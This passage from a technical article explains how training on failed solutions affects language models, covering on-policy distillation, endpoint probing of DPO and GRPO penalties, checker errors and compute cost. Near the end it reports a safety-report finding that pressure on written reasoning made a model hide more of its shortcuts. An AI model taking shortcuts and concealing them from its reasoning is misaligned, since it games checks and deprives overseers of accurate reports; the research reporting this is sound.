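Lin, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *ReNIO*, found a clearer advantage for failures, but in a setting where a teacher model supplies corrections. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities p_S towards the teacher's p_T on the student's own text. Apart from a baseline, the push against a sampled token y_t is proportional to

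$$\ell_t = \log p_S(y_t) - \log p_T(y_t)$$

Suppose the student gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The weight is then log 6, or 1.79. A routine token with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97 has a weight of 0.01. Training therefore strongly corrects a failed solution where the student's probability is far above the teacher's, and leaves its sound steps almost unchanged. It also raises the probability of the teacher's top token at each corrected point, which a penalty alone can't do.

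The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B. One copy of the student trained only on its correct solutions and another only on its wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong solutions scored 2.6 points higher on average across the math competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. In a second version, where the teacher was a frozen copy of the student in thinking mode, it scored 2.5 points higher.

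The copies trained on wrong solutions also wrote longer answers, with more words such as "wait" and "maybe". Lin and colleagues think training on correct solutions mainly strengthens what the student already does well and makes it overconfident.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of failure from the effect of difficulty. Wrong solutions come mostly from harder problems, and Lin and colleagues do not describe matching the two sets by problem. The student may have learned more from its wrong solutions because the problems were harder, or because it disagreed with the teacher more often. The results are evidence that failures are useful when something better than the student can correct them, but they are weak evidence about penalties in ordinary self-training, where only a checker is available.

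Lin and colleagues then tried to favour failures without checking any answers. Their method, ReNIO, selects the tokens where the student is much more confident than the teacher and gives more weight to solutions in which this disagreement is large. Average accuracy rose from 40.4% to 42.0% with the 8B teacher, and from 40.8% to 42.8% with a frozen copy of the student as teacher. Each score comes from whichever of several checkpoints did best on the test problems. The gain also depends on details such as the limit on very large ratios. Without that limit, accuracy fell to 40.1%, slightly below the unweighted method.

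### What penalties do during training

The revised version of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examines how penalties act over a whole training run. Its method, endpoint probing, starts from the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, which are called endpoints. The researchers then go back to earlier checkpoints and measure whether each part of the loss was pushing the model towards or away from those answers.

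If L_end is the ordinary SFT loss on the endpoints and L is one part of the training loss, the score is

$$\delta = \nabla L_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla L$$

A positive score means a small step to reduce L also makes the endpoints more likely. Gradients add, so the score for the whole loss is the sum of one score for the rewards and one for the penalties. The scores closely matched the actual change after a single update.

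When the researchers trained Llama models to forget certain facts using only penalties, the score stayed positive throughout. Penalties alone can therefore push a model in a consistent direction, which fits the success of training on failures alone in mathematics.

With DPO, the effect of penalizing rejected replies depended on the prompts and the stage of training. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on chat preferences from UltraFeedback. For new prompts from the same dataset, most of the effect came from raising the probability of preferred replies, and the penalties had no clear effect on the final answers. For similar prompts from a different dataset, the preferred replies initially moved the model towards its final answers, while the penalties moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

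Pushing the model away from the final answers can still be useful. Removing the penalties early in DPO training lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the rewards for preferred replies late in training. In each case, the removed part had been limiting the other part, even though it seemed to be working against the outcome.

With PPO and GRPO, rewards pushed the model towards its final answers throughout training and penalties pushed it away, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The GRPO experiment used Gemma4-E4B and a function-calling dataset. The researchers suggest that the penalties keep the model exploring alternatives, which would explain why entropy falls more slowly when training includes failures.

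The scores could also have opposite signs because correct and failed solutions share a lot of text, much of which probably appears in the final model's answers too. Rewards make this shared text more likely and penalties make it less likely, so the signs could differ even if the penalties did nothing for exploration. Also, endpoint probing measures progress towards the final model's answers, which may be wrong.

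The best evidence that the stage of training matters comes from experiments that varied the penalties. In a modified DPO, the researchers gradually moved the weight from the preferred replies to the rejected ones. For GRPO, they tried weakening the penalties periodically, scaling them by a constant, or strengthening them as the model solved more problems on every try. The modified methods did better than the originals in every test, with three runs each, including one on MATH500 with Qwen3-0.6B. They also had more settings to tune, which may account for some of the gain.

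### When discarding failures is safer

A checker sometimes rejects a correct solution. Discarding that solution loses one good example, whereas penalising it makes the model less likely to produce a correct answer.

Suppose the checker rejects one of the two correct pencil solutions because the model wrote "nine dollars" instead of 9. Filtering still trains on the other. REINFORCE gives the accepted solution a reward of 1 and the rejected one −1, so the reward and penalty cancel wherever the two solutions share text. GRPO is less vulnerable because it gives the accepted solution a weight of 2.65 and the rejected one only −0.38.

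The risk is greatest on problems that the model usually solves. If the true success rate is s and the checker rejects a share ρ of correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the share of apparent failures that are actually correct is

$$\frac{s\rho}{1 - s + s\rho}$$

With ρ at 10%, checker errors make up 0.5% of the failures on a problem with a success rate of 5%, 3% on the pencil problem, and 47% on a problem with a success rate of 90%. So the same checker can be reliable enough for penalizing failures on hard problems but much too unreliable on easy ones. As a model improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, so checker errors make up a larger share of its failures. This may partly explain why an audit of one set of "wrong" mathematics solutions attributed 71% of them to errors in the answer key or the checker.

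As with verifiers, systematic labelling errors do more damage than random ones. If the checker always rejects correct answers written as decimals, filtering makes them less likely indirectly, by training on fractions, while penalties directly lower the probability of the correct solutions it rejected. Reusing stored samples adds to the risk, since training can penalise the same mislabelled solution in every pass.

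When the checker is likely to make errors, a second check on apparent failures would help most on easy problems, where few samples fail and many of those failures may be the checker's mistakes. Discarding these failures also does little harm, because there are plenty of correct solutions to learn from.

Penalties also act only on what the checker can detect. Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

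Filtering doesn't avoid this problem completely. If the checker rejects a shortcut only when the written reasoning mentions it, filtering will keep solutions with hidden shortcuts and train the model to imitate them. It is then safer to improve the checker or have it judge solutions without their written reasoning.

### The cost of training on failures

Failed samples have already been generated, but training on them takes additional compute. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because training calculates gradients as well as probabilities.

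If generating one solution takes 1 unit of compute, training on it takes 3. For the pencil problem, generating eight solutions takes 8 units. Training on the two correct ones adds 6, for a total of 14, while training on all eight adds 24, for a total of 32. With filtering, 32 units would be enough to generate about 18 solutions and train on the four or five correct ones. A fair comparison would give filtering these extra samples.

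In practice, the difference is often smaller, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses the hardware much less efficiently than training does. If sampling takes 87% of the energy, as estimated for OLMo 3 32B Think, and training takes the other 13%, then removing three-quarters of the training by discarding failures saves only about 10% of the total.

Comparing methods by the number of training rounds ignores how much computation each round takes. The early lead of filtering over GRPO would be larger per unit of computation, because filtering trains on fewer solutions in each round. As the model improves, more samples pass the filter. At a success rate of 75%, filtering trains on six of eight samples, while a penalty-only method trains on two and so needs less computation for training.

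More detailed corrections change what training requires in other ways. Step-level pairs need many extra samples to reduce the number of problems eightfold. On-policy distillation needs a teacher to score the student's text, but it doesn't need a final answer, so the student can stop early. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, extending the student's text from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens nearly tripled the training time. The longer text raised average accuracy only from 40.4% to 41.4% with the 8B teacher, and lowered it from 40.8% to 38.7% when the teacher was a frozen copy of the student.
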